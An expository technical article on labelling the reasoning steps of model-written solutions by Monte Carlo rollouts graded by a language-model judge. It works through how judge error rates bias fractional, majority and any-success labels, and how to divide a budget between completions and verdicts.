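# Labelling reasoning steps by Monte Carlo rollouts when a language model grades the results

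## How rollout step labels work, and why a model sometimes grades them

Monte Carlo step labelling automatically marks each step of a language model's written solution to a problem, such as one in mathematics. To label a step, a developer gives a model the question and the solution up to that step, has the model finish the solution several times, and counts how many attempts succeed. The counting is simplest when a program can compare each final answer with a known correct one. Many tasks have no such answer, so some developers use a second language model to grade the attempts, although it also makes mistakes.

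### What step labels are for

A grade on the final answer does little to show a developer where a solution went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, points out that most model-written solutions to hard problems contain an error, so one more failing grade adds little information. Step labels show where the mistake is, and they also expose solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which an answer check misses.

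Developers use step labels to train a process reward model (PRM), a model that scores the steps of new solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that early work used PRMs mainly for re-ranking, in which a model writes many solutions to one problem and the developer keeps the one with the best PRM score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get a single score for each solution; other researchers take the lowest step score. A PRM can also guide a search, so that the program drops a partial solution as soon as its steps score badly and uses the computation on others. In reinforcement learning, a PRM supplies a reward after every step instead of one at the end. When re-ranking 100 candidate solutions per question from recent American school exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the OpenAI PRM picked a correct answer for 72.9%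 of the questions, against 63.8% for a model trained only on whole-solution grades, although the two had different training sets.

Human annotators labelled the steps used to train that PRM, marking each one positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on roughly 100,000 solutions and kept about 800,000 of the labels. To join the main phase of the work, annotators had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a 30-question test. Labelling harder mathematics takes even longer. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), specialists spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, an average of at least sixteen minutes a step, including reviews.

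### The Math-Shepherd procedure

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with computation by redefining a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to evaluate a position by playing on from it many times.

Wang and colleagues started with problems whose answers were known. Two models each wrote fifteen solutions to every training problem, and the researchers removed duplicates and split the remaining solutions into steps. For each step, they formed a prefix, which is the question plus all steps up to and including that step. Another model, the completer, continued from the prefix to a final answer eight times, with random sampling so that the continuations differed. Each continuation is called a completion, or rollout. An exact checker, a program that compares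 a final answer with the known one, marked each completion as a success or a failure, and the number of successes became the step's label. A ten-step solution therefore takes about eighty completions. The researchers labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems this way.

There is more than one way to turn the count of correct completions into a label. In one problem from the OpenAI data, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. Suppose a solution correctly reaches 5x = 2(3x − 7) but then expands it to 5x = 6x − 7, forgetting to double the 7. The completer writes eight completions from that prefix. Five keep the error and get x = 7, while three correct it and get 14.

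The any-success label ("hard estimation" in the papers) marks a step correct if at least one completion succeeds, so here the faulty step counts as correct. The fractional label ("soft estimation") is the share of completions that succeed, here 3/8, or 0.375. The majority label is positive only if more than half of the completions succeed, so here it is negative. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority label in a pipeline where a language model does the grading.

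| Successes out of eight | Any-success label | Majority label | Fractional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | incorrect | negative | 0 |
| 1 | correct | negative | 0.125 |
| 3 | correct | negative | 0.375 |
| 4 | correct | negative | 0.5 |
| 5 | correct | positive | 0.625 |
| 8 | correct | positive | 1 |

The any-success label is more likely to be "correct" when more completions are sampled. If one completion in ten from a prefix succeeds, the step has a 57% chance of being labelled "correct" with eight completions and a 97% chance with thirty-two.

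Wang and colleagues used a PRM trained on any-success labels as the source of reward for Mistral-7B, a small open model of the time. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school set GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the competition set MATH, though later models score far higher. On 160 steps that they marked by hand, any-success labels from four completions were right 86% of the time. Labels from more completions were less accurate, which they attributed to false positives.

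### Tasks without an exact checker

Rollout labels depend on the checker that grades the results. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for tasks that may lack reference answers, gives the usual examples of a symbolic verifier for mathematics and unit tests for code. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues expected that answers would no longer be easy to check in more complex domains.

Rule-based checking can fail even in mathematics, because two correct versions of a matrix or piecewise function can look quite different. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) gathered 168 cases in which the rule-based checker math-verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. o3's verdict matched the human label in 94.05% of them. The sample holds only disagreements, so it does not give either grader's error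 rate on ordinary answers. A proof has no short answer to compare, so a grader has to follow the argument line by line.

Exact checkers are mostly unavailable outside mathematics. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from exact matching towards factual accuracy, verified citations, coherent structure and coverage of the key points for research reports that a model compiles from many documents. Requests with several requirements are also hard to check, because a response may meet only some of them. Shen and colleagues observe that a good tutoring reply is one that helps the student later on, which can't be judged from the reply alone. They similarly note that a solution's explanation can be unclear to the person who asked for it even when the answer is checkable.

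### Judges with and without a reference answer

A judge is a language model that grades finished completions in place of an exact checker. It can do two different jobs. In the first, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) formalises, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. This judge works much like an exact checker that tolerates differences in wording and notation. The rollout labels still depend on an answer that somebody established beforehand, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats this dependence as a basic property of the method.

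The judge's other job is to grade quality without a reference answer. It receives the question and the completion, perhaps with a list of criteria, and grades whether the result is good. In practice, a completion then succeeds when the judge accepts it.

Writing a reference for every task would not always help in the second situation. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helps judges on questions with a single right answer but not on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. For summaries, a judge with a correct reference summary scored 0.552, and a judge with neither reference nor source scored 0.565. On a benchmark of claims drawn from documents, access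 to the source material raised three judges' scores from between 0.565 and 0.587 to between 0.775 and 0.795. So an "unaided" judge, meaning one without a reference, may or may not have the source, and results for one kind do not carry over to the other.

### True success, judged success and the judge's error rates

For a given prefix and completer, the true success rate, V, is the probability that a completion is really acceptable. The judged success rate, W, is the probability that the judge accepts a completion. The fractional label estimates V when a reliable exact checker grades the completions, and W when a judge does.

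A judge's true positive rate, t, is how often it accepts acceptable completions, and its false positive rate, f, is how often it accepts unacceptable ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimates, and notes that most existing pipelines either take the judge's verdicts as truth or patch them with heuristics. The difference t minus f is called Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts 80% of acceptable completions and 80% of unacceptable ones has a J of 0, and every prefix it grades will appear to have a success rate of 0.8. J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so the 0.775 above corresponds to a J of 0.55, and the 0.565 to a J of 0.13.

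These definitions depend on what "really acceptable" means. For a problem with a known answer, it means that the final answer is right. For a lesson or a report, it can only mean that people would accept it, so we also have to specify which people and what instructions they are given. Shen and colleagues calibrate their judge to the expected human judgment, which is in effect the average rating over annotators. Under that approach, a completion is acceptable when most members of a specified panel would accept it, and t and f measure the judge against the panel as a whole.

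A single expert is a poor standard for a judge because experts disagree so much. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of research reports written by models. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, and the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, with a wide margin of error (54% to 80%). In *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, judges agreed with experts in 72.9% of pairwise comparisons, more often than the experts agreed among themselves, but the sample was small and kept only items with strong expert consensus. A judge can get such results without outdoing the experts. If 70% of experts prefer one report of a pair, two experts drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random expert 70% of the time.

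### Two gaps

A PRM trained on judge-graded rollouts learns from W, but its developer may well want it to learn step quality, meaning whether a careful human annotator would mark the step itself as sound. Two gaps separate W from step quality.

One problem is that V can differ from step quality. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that the correctness of a step is a property of the reasoning and should not change with the completer, but the rollout label does. A strong completer can repair bad steps. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, show a case in which completions reach the right answer despite an obvious error in step six. A weak completer can go wrong after sound steps. V also depends on the whole prefix, not only the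 latest step. On a very hard question, V is low before the first step and may stay low after a flawless one, so Sun and colleagues compare the success rate after a step with the rate from the question alone.

Whether this gap is a defect depends on what the PRM is for. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers define a PRM as a value function, which predicts eventual success, while others define it as a test of step correctness. V may be enough for steering a search, but not for finding errors in a proof, and Pandit and colleagues criticize PRMs for measuring only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. Rollout labels disagree with human labels even when the final answers are checked exactly, so the gap exists even without a model grading the results.

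The gap between V and W comes from the judge. In the fraction problem, suppose the correct answer, 14, is not available for checking and the judge makes the same mistake as the solution when it expands the bracket. It accepts the five completions that end in 7 and rejects the three that end in 14. The fractional label rises from 0.375 to 0.625, and the majority label becomes positive. Sampling more completions would not help, because they all share the prefix that contains the faulty line, and the judge misses it every time. A judging mistake that recurs across completions from one prefix is a shared error. Judging mistakes that occur independently across completions also move W away from V, but t and f determine how far.

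## Theory: how a judge's errors change the average label

### The formula for W

The simplest case is a judge whose error rates, t and f, are the same for every prefix. A share V of the completions from a prefix is acceptable, and the judge accepts a fraction t of these. The remaining share, 1 − V, is unacceptable, and the judge accepts a fraction f of it by mistake. Adding the two gives the judged success rate:

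W = tV + f(1 − V) = f + (t − f)V = f + JV

Statisticians have long used this relation to correct for imperfect medical tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, credit the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to benchmarks, where V is a model's accuracy over many questions and W is the share of its answers that the judge marks correct. In step labelling, every prefix has its own V and W.

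### What happens to the fractional label

Lee and colleagues work through an example of a judge with f = 0.3 and t = 0.9, so that J = 0.6 and W = 0.3 + 0.6V. If this judge graded rollouts, a step from which no completion succeeds would get an average fractional label of 0.3 instead of 0, and a step from which every completion succeeds would get 0.9 instead of 1. The average label would be too high when V is below 0.75, too low when V is above 0.75, and correct at 0.75. In general, it is correct when V = f/(f + 1 − t).

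A step with a higher V also has a higher W as long as J is above 0, but the order reverses if J is negative. The judge's errors multiply the difference between any two steps by J, so a gap of 0.2 in V becomes a gap of 0.12 in W for this judge. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linear relation for the expected reward in reinforcement learning, where the sign of J determines whether training helps or harms.

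Whether the order of the labels is enough depends on how a developer uses them. A search that drops the partial solutions with the lowest scores needs only the order. So does re-ranking solutions by their lowest step score, because an increasing linear function doesn't change which score is lowest.

Multiplying step scores can rank a wrong solution above a correct one. Suppose a PRM has learned W exactly from the judge above. A solution with 21 steps, each with a V of 1, scores 0.9 to the power of 21, or 0.109. A ten-step solution with a V of 1 until the last step, where V falls to 0, scores higher, at 0.9 to the power of 9, times 0.3, or 0.116. Multiplying V instead of W would give the two solutions scores of 1 and 0. The judge's errors also shrink the ratios between step scores. A step that raises V from 0.1 to 0.4 quadruples the chance of success, but it raises W only from 0.36 to 0.54,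 a factor of 1.5.

### The any-success label gets worse with more completions

A judge's false positives do much more damage to the any-success label than to the average label, because one mistaken acceptance is enough to mark a step correct even when all its completions are wrong. If the judge accepts each wrong completion with probability f, such a step with N completions is labelled correct with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N.

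| False positive rate, f | 4 completions | 8 completions | 16 completions | 32 completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 0.30 | 76% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

An exact checker that never accepts a wrong answer would give 0% in every cell. With a judge, sampling more completions makes the label worse, and in the limit every step is labelled "correct". To mislabel fewer than 5% of hopeless steps with eight completions, a developer would need a judge with an f below 0.0064, or about one mistaken acceptance in 156 unacceptable completions.

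Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same mechanism when a model resamples solutions until one passes a verifier, such as a set of unit tests. Resampling does not lower the probability that the verifier passes a wrong solution, so errors of this kind cap the procedure's accuracy. In their experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

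With the any-success label, even a low rate of such errors can greatly reduce the number of steps labelled incorrect. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied VisualPRM400K-v1.1, a visual reasoning dataset with about 565,000 solutions and 3.17 million labelled steps. Each label comes from sixteen completions whose final answers were compared with known ones. Only 3.57% of the steps had no successful completion and so counted as incorrect. If a judge with an f of 0.10 had graded the same completions, it would have accepted at least one wrong completion for 81% of those steps. Leaving aside correct completions that the judge wrongly rejected, the share of steps labelled incorrect would have fallen to about 0.7%, and the PRM would have had few examples of bad steps to learn from.

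Li and colleagues also found signs that weak positive labels hurt even when the answers are checked. They trained one PRM on the quarter of solutions with the lowest success rates, and another on a quarter chosen to favour solutions with both correct and incorrect steps. The shares of incorrect steps were similar (12.57% and 11.02%), but the second PRM did better. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to "pseudo-positive" steps, which count as correct because a few of the sixteen completions happened to succeed. A judge's false positives would add more such labels.

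### The majority label moves its cut-off

The majority label resists occasional false positives. With f = 0.10 and eight completions, the judge accepts more than four completions from a step whose completions are all wrong less than once in 2,000 attempts, whereas the any-success label is wrong for such a step 57% of the time. However, the judge's errors change how often a step's completions must be correct for the step to be likely to get a positive majority label.

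With many completions, a step gets a positive label if W is above 0.5. Putting f + JV in place of W and solving for V gives the condition

V > (0.5 − f)/J

With an exact checker, this cut-off is 0.5. The judge with f = 0.3 and t = 0.9 lowers it to 0.33, so steps from which most completions fail can count as positive. A strict judge with f = 0.1 and t = 0.7 has the same J, 0.6, but raises the cut-off to 0.67. A developer therefore can't work out the cut-off from J alone.

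If f is 0.5 or more and J is positive, the cut-off is at or below 0, and every step with any chance of success is labelled positive in the long run. If t is 0.5 or less, no step is labelled positive in the long run. Real judges have come close to the first case and reached the second. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had models judge the reasoning in answers to multiple-choice questions after removing the final answer letter. On mathematics answers by the small model Gemma 3 12B, the judge Mistral Large had an f of 0.491 and a t of 0.887. In step labelling, those rates would put the cut-off at 0.02. On the same model's engineering answers, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a t of 0.475, so it would label most steps negative even if every completion were correct.

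The cut-off stays at 0.5 if the judge's errors are symmetric, meaning it rejects acceptable completions at the same rate as it accepts unacceptable ones. Then t = 1 − f, J = 1 − 2f, and the two factors cancel.

### An example with eight completions

With only a few completions, chance also affects whether a step falls above or below the cut-off. Suppose a judge is 75.8% accurate, a figure from the labelling system of Shen and colleagues, and its errors are symmetric and independent across completions. Suppose also that a step gets a positive label only if the judge accepts more than four of its eight completions. Then t = 0.758, f = 0.242 and J = 0.516.

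For a good step with V = 0.7, W is 0.242 + 0.516 × 0.7, or 0.603. The number of acceptances in eight rollouts follows a binomial distribution with success probability W. The probability of five or more, which gives a positive label, is 60%, compared with 81% for an exact checker. For a poor step with V = 0.3, W is 0.397, and the probability of a positive label is 17%, compared with 6%. The judge roughly doubles the rate of wrong labels for the good step and almost triples it for the poor one. With either grader, the good step is mislabelled more often than the poor one because a four-four tie counts as negative.

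Symmetry is a strong assumption, since an accuracy figure doesn't show which way the errors go. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable completions, a lenient judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.384 would have the same 75.8% accuracy and the same J as the symmetric judge, but its majority labels would be quite different.

| True success rate, V | Positive with an exact checker | Positive with the symmetric judge | Positive with the lenient judge |
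|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 17% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 60% | 88% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 99% |

The lenient judge does better than the symmetric one on good steps but much worse on poor ones, so it is worse for finding mistakes, even though the two have the same accuracy and the same J. The any-success label would be of little use with either judge, because even the symmetric one would accept at least one of eight completions from a hopeless step 89% of the time.

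### When the error rates depend on the prefix

So far, t and f have been the same for every prefix. If they vary, each prefix s has its own version of the formula:

W(s) = f(s) + J(s)V(s)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this relation for any labels whose probability of being flipped depends on the item. It shows that constant error rates only rescale the differences between items, while error rates that vary between items can change their order.

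A judge's errors can reverse the order of two steps' average labels. Suppose a model is advising a tenant on how to recover a deposit. One partial answer looks up the rule for the tenant's state, which is a sound step. Another falsely claims that federal law gives every landlord thirty days to return a deposit, and quotes a plausible-sounding statute. Most completions of the second answer build on the false deadline, though a few correct it. The judge recognises good advice equally well in both cases, but it is much more likely to accept bad advice that cites a statute.

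| | Sound step | Wrong but convincing step |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, V | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| True positive rate, t | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False positive rate, f | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Youden's J | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Judged success rate, W | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The wrong step gets the higher label although its completions succeed a third as often. The judge is better than chance on both prefixes, so a positive J on every prefix does not guarantee that the labels rank steps correctly. With the other numbers held fixed, the wrong step gets the higher label once its f exceeds 0.5.

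Fiedler measured a reversal of this kind between two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, but Mistral Large, the judge, put them at 69.9% and 82.6%. The main reason was a difference in t. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, while its false positive rates were closer, at 60.5% and 65.2%. The same arithmetic applies to prefixes, although this comparison is between models. The result also shows that a judge can cause a reversal by rejecting correct answers.

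The fraction problem, where the judge makes the same mistake as the solution, is the extreme case. For that prefix, t is 0, f is 1 and J is −1, so W is 1 − V. Menon and colleagues assume that J is above 0 for every item, so their results do not cover such cases.

Under that assumption, Menon and colleagues prove two more favourable results. One concerns errors that are symmetric for each item but more frequent for some items than others. Such errors leave the cut-off at 0.5 for every item, so the majority label would still be right with enough completions. Fractional labels could still rank steps in the wrong order. If the judge errs 40% of the time on a step with V = 0.9 and 5% of the time on a step with V = 0.7, W is 0.58 for the first step and 0.68 for the second. Any cut-off other than 0.5 would also move by different amounts for steps with different error rates.

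The other result gives conditions under which the order is preserved. Roughly, errors must be most frequent for borderline items, where V is near 0.5, and become rarer as V approaches 0 or 1. There is also a condition on how the difference between the two error rates changes. Menon and colleagues think this pattern of errors is plausible for human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder items. A wrong but convincing step breaks the pattern, because the judge errs often even though V is low.

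### How a step can change the judge's error rate

A false premise near the start of a solution is the most direct route, because every completion inherits it and the reasoning that follows can be consistent with it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example from a question about the Green Day song "21 Guns". The model first places the song on the wrong album, then reasons coherently from that mistake to a wrong name. Weak judges accepted answers like this more often when they could see the reasoning.

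Figures from Tu and colleagues imply that when the small judge Qwen3-8B graded its own answers to factual questions, showing it the reasoning raised f from 0.50 to 0.86 and t from 0.84 to 0.96, but lowered J from 0.35 to 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, became stricter on the same answers when shown the reasoning. Its f fell from 0.29 to 0.08 and its t from 0.91 to 0.56. The text before the answer therefore changed both judges' error rates, in opposite directions. The experiment compares answers with and without reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much f varies between two prefixes that both contain reasoning.

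Coherent mistakes are also harder to detect when a stronger model writes them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fifteen models judge one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. In individual cases, they found that the stronger models' early mistakes "propagate coherently", while weaker models contradicted themselves in ways that judges noticed. In rollouts, a strong completer may repair more bad steps, but when it fails to repair one, the judge may be more likely to accept its wrong solution.

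Zhou and colleagues found that t also depends on the problem. Judges recognised correct solutions less often on hard problems, often because they worked out their own answer and got it wrong. This matters less for two steps in the same solution, since the problem is the same, but it matters when a PRM learns from many problems at once. With f = 0.2 and V = 0.7, a step on an easy problem with t = 0.9 has a W of 0.69, while an equally promising step on a hard problem with t = 0.6 has a W of 0.48. The majority label would usually be positive for the first step and negative for the second.

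How a step supports its conclusion can change a judge's error rates even when the conclusion is the same. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen judges an image, a question and a fixed answer, with or without a plausible explanation. When the explanation was the chain of reasoning that a model had written with the answer, the average f rose from 0.576 to 0.714 and the average t from 0.767 to 0.883. J fell only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17. If rollouts were judged at these rates, a prefix with V = 0 would have a W of 0.714 at the higher rates, and a prefix judged at the lower rates would need a V above 0.72 to get a higher W. These rates are averages over judges on visual questions, and two of the fourteen, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

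Persuasive language seems to matter less than support for the particular answer. Cai and colleagues also tested 41 persuasion techniques, and on average these misled the judges no more than a plain justification did. A technique's effect did not correlate with how rhetorical it sounded. An explanation borrowed from a different question made the judges more likely to reject the answer. Text that supported the particular answer made them more likely to accept it, and a convincing wrong step supplies such text to all of its completions.

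Other features of wording do affect judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that many judges are easily distracted by phrases that express certainty or doubt. A step that states a guess as a fact, or omits a caveat, could therefore change the verdict on every completion that relies on it, although the study did not test rollouts. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether a judge notices steps that researchers have altered. The altered steps that the model o4-mini missed contained more procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", while those it caught contained more concrete mathematical expressions, which are easier to check.

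Wording can also count against a correct step. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into otherwise fluent reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. A clumsy but correct step may therefore lower t for its completions, and a fluent wrong step may raise f for its completions. Both effects make a reversal more likely.

### Why more completions do not help

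For a fixed prefix s, the verdicts are independent, and the judge accepts each completion with probability W(s). As the number of completions grows, the average verdict approaches W(s), not V(s), because any shared error is already included in the judge's error rates for that prefix.

In the tenant example, the wrong step has a V of 0.2. With an exact checker, its majority label would be positive 1% of the time with eight completions and almost never with more. With the judge, W is 0.64, and extra completions make the wrong label more likely. The probability of a positive label is 68% with eight completions, 93% with thirty-two and over 98% with sixty-four. In the earlier example, where the judge's errors are symmetric and constant, extra completions help, and the good step's probability of a positive label rises from 60% with eight completions to 94% with sixty-four.

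A developer cannot distinguish these two situations by label stability alone, because in both, repeated rollouts agree more closely as their number grows. The developer also needs outside evidence about the completions, such as human grades.

Rollouts do not remove errors that the judge repeats across completions, which limits an argument that Shen and colleagues make for them. When rollouts are expensive, as in dialogues that need real users, Shen and colleagues have the judge grade the unfinished response directly, and they describe this as giving up some of the robustness of rollouts to reduce cost. Rollouts do average out mistakes that vary between completions. They also show the judge where a step leads, which may expose an error that is hard to see in the step alone.

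## Theory: variance, cost and statistical correction

A judge-graded label approaches W as the number of completions grows. Developers often stop at eight completions, so chance also affects the label. They pay for every completion and every verdict.

### Three parts of a label's error

Suppose a developer samples N completions from a prefix and asks the judge for M separate verdicts on each. The fractional label is then the share of the N × M verdicts in which the judge accepts the completion.

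Part of the label's error comes from which completions the completer happens to write. The judge is more likely to accept some completions than others, and the between-completion variance, B, is the variance of its acceptance probability across completions. With N completions, this adds B/N to the variance of the label, so its contribution shrinks as N grows.

A judge that samples its output adds to the error because it can accept a completion once and reject the same text the next time. If it accepts a particular completion with probability a, a single verdict on that completion has variance a(1 − a). Averaging this over completions gives the verdict variance, U, which adds U/(NM) to the variance of the label.

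The gap between W and V, which includes any shared error, makes up the rest. It does not depend on N or M:

expected squared error = (W − V)² + B/N + U/(NM)

B and U add to W(1 − W), so with one verdict per completion the variance is W(1 − W)/N, however consistent the judge is.

In the tenant example, the wrong but convincing step has V = 0.2 and W = 0.64, so the squared gap between them is 0.194. With eight completions and one verdict each, the variance is 0.029, and the squared gap makes up 87% of the expected squared error. With sixty-four completions, it makes up 98%.

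*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of a benchmark score in much the same way. The variance from chance in the tested model's answers shrinks with more answers, and the remaining noise shrinks with more verdicts. The variance from some judges being stricter than others shrinks only with more judges. Mistakes shared by the whole panel don't shrink at all, because the statistical model measures each judge against the panel's average.

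Narrow error bars can therefore mislead. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the target less often as the number of items grew, because they left out variation from the choice of judge and prompt. An interval around a step's label would likewise tighten around W and eventually exclude V.

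### Small samples with an exact checker

Eight completions give a rough estimate even when an exact checker replaces the judge. The checker removes the verdict variance and the gap between W and V, but the estimate still has a variance of V(1 − V)/N. For a step with V = 0.5, the standard error with eight completions is 0.18, and 29% of labels differ from V by 0.25 or more.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that the Monte Carlo estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on the same N results. They conclude that variance, not bias, limits the accuracy of labels when results are checked exactly, and that a developer can reduce this variance only by sampling more or by adding outside information.

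The method takes that information from the next step. The V of a prefix equals the average V of the prefixes the completer might reach one step later. The success rate after the next step is therefore a second, noisier estimate of the current step's V, and the developer already has the completions for it. In a simulation, a weighted average of the two estimates with eight completions was about as precise as a plain estimate with ten.

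Sun, Li and colleagues tested the method on 180,000 solutions with eight completions per step. A PRM built on DeepSeekMath-7B, a small open model, picked a correct answer from 32 candidates on 25.8% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 23.6% without the method. A PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.0% with or without the method, but gained between 0.2 and 1.2 points from it when there were 64 or 128 candidates. Sampling error therefore affects the trained PRM, but the method brings only a small and uneven gain.

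The same averaging would work with a judge, because the W of a prefix is also the average W one step later. It would reduce the noise around W but would not change the gap between W and V.

### Dividing a budget between completions and verdicts

A developer with a fixed budget can buy more completions or more verdicts on each one. If a completion costs c and a verdict costs k, a budget of C pays for N = C/(c + kM) completions. Substituting this for N in the two chance terms gives a variance of

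(B + U/M)(c + kM)/C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on M. One is BkM, which grows with M, and the other is Uc/M, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of verdicts per completion is

M* = √((c/k) × (U/B))

Judging each completion more than once is worthwhile when generating completions takes a lot of compute, judging them takes little, and the judge is inconsistent. If the judge always gives the same completion the same verdict, U is 0 and repeated verdicts add no information.

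Suppose half the completions from a prefix are acceptable, and the judge accepts each acceptable completion with probability 0.9 and each unacceptable one with probability 0.1. Then B is 0.16 and U is 0.09. Consider two cases. In the first, the completions are long derivations and the verdict is a single word, so a completion takes sixteen times as much compute as a verdict. In the second, the completions are short replies and the judge reasons at length, so a verdict takes four times as much compute as a completion.

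| | Cheap judging | Expensive judging |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a completion, c | 16 | 1 |
| Cost of a verdict, k | 1 | 4 |
| Best number of verdicts, M* | 3 | 0.375, so 1 in practice |
| Total budget | 136 | 40 |
| Standard error with 8 completions, 1 verdict each | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Standard error with repeated verdicts | 0.165 (7 completions, 3 verdicts each) | 0.226 (4 completions, 2 verdicts each) |

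Even when judging takes little compute, three verdicts per completion reduce the standard error by only 7%. When judging takes a lot of compute, a second verdict makes the estimate noticeably worse because it halves the number of completions. In general, two verdicts are better than one only if (c/k) × (U/B) is above 2.

Zhu and colleagues study the limiting case, where the budget counts judge calls but not completions, so M* is 0. They prove that grading many answers once each, with the judges taking turns, gives a variance no higher than having every judge grade each of fewer answers. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for benchmarks, in which the best number of items rises with the differences between items and falls with the noise between repeated calls to the judge.

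Repeating calls also did little to reduce the standard error in a safety benchmark that Messing analysed. Three judges with three prompt wordings each would cut the error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Five wordings and eight repeats of every call would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error by only another 5%.

The rule for M* assumes that the developer averages the verdicts. Taking a majority vote on each completion instead changes t and f. If the judge accepts a particular wrong completion 60% of the time, a majority vote of three verdicts accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of many verdicts almost always accepts it.

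Some methods divide the budget unevenly. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) collects more verdicts on the items where verdicts vary most, to reduce the largest error on any item. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) considers judges that differ in price and noise, and weights each judge by the inverse of its variance. Both approaches reduce chance variation, but variance does not measure correctness, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time has a variance of 0.

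A developer can also vary the number of completions from prefix to prefix. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In its data, many prefixes had success rates near 0 or 1, where another completion adds little information. The method directs completions to prefixes likely to produce both successes and failures. With the same amount of sampling, this raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy by 2.8 points on questions that need several searches.

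With a judge, the method would give extra completions to prefixes where W, not V, is near 0.5. If f is 0.43, a prefix that never leads to a good result has a W of 0.43, so the method would treat it as almost maximally uncertain and give it extra completions too.

### The cost of a ten-step solution

Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions and 80 verdicts. *Athena* (2025) gives the general rule that labelling K steps with T completions each takes T × K times as much work as grading the whole solution once. At ten steps per solution and eight completions per step, the 440,000 solutions that Wang and colleagues labelled for Math-Shepherd would need about 35 million verdicts.

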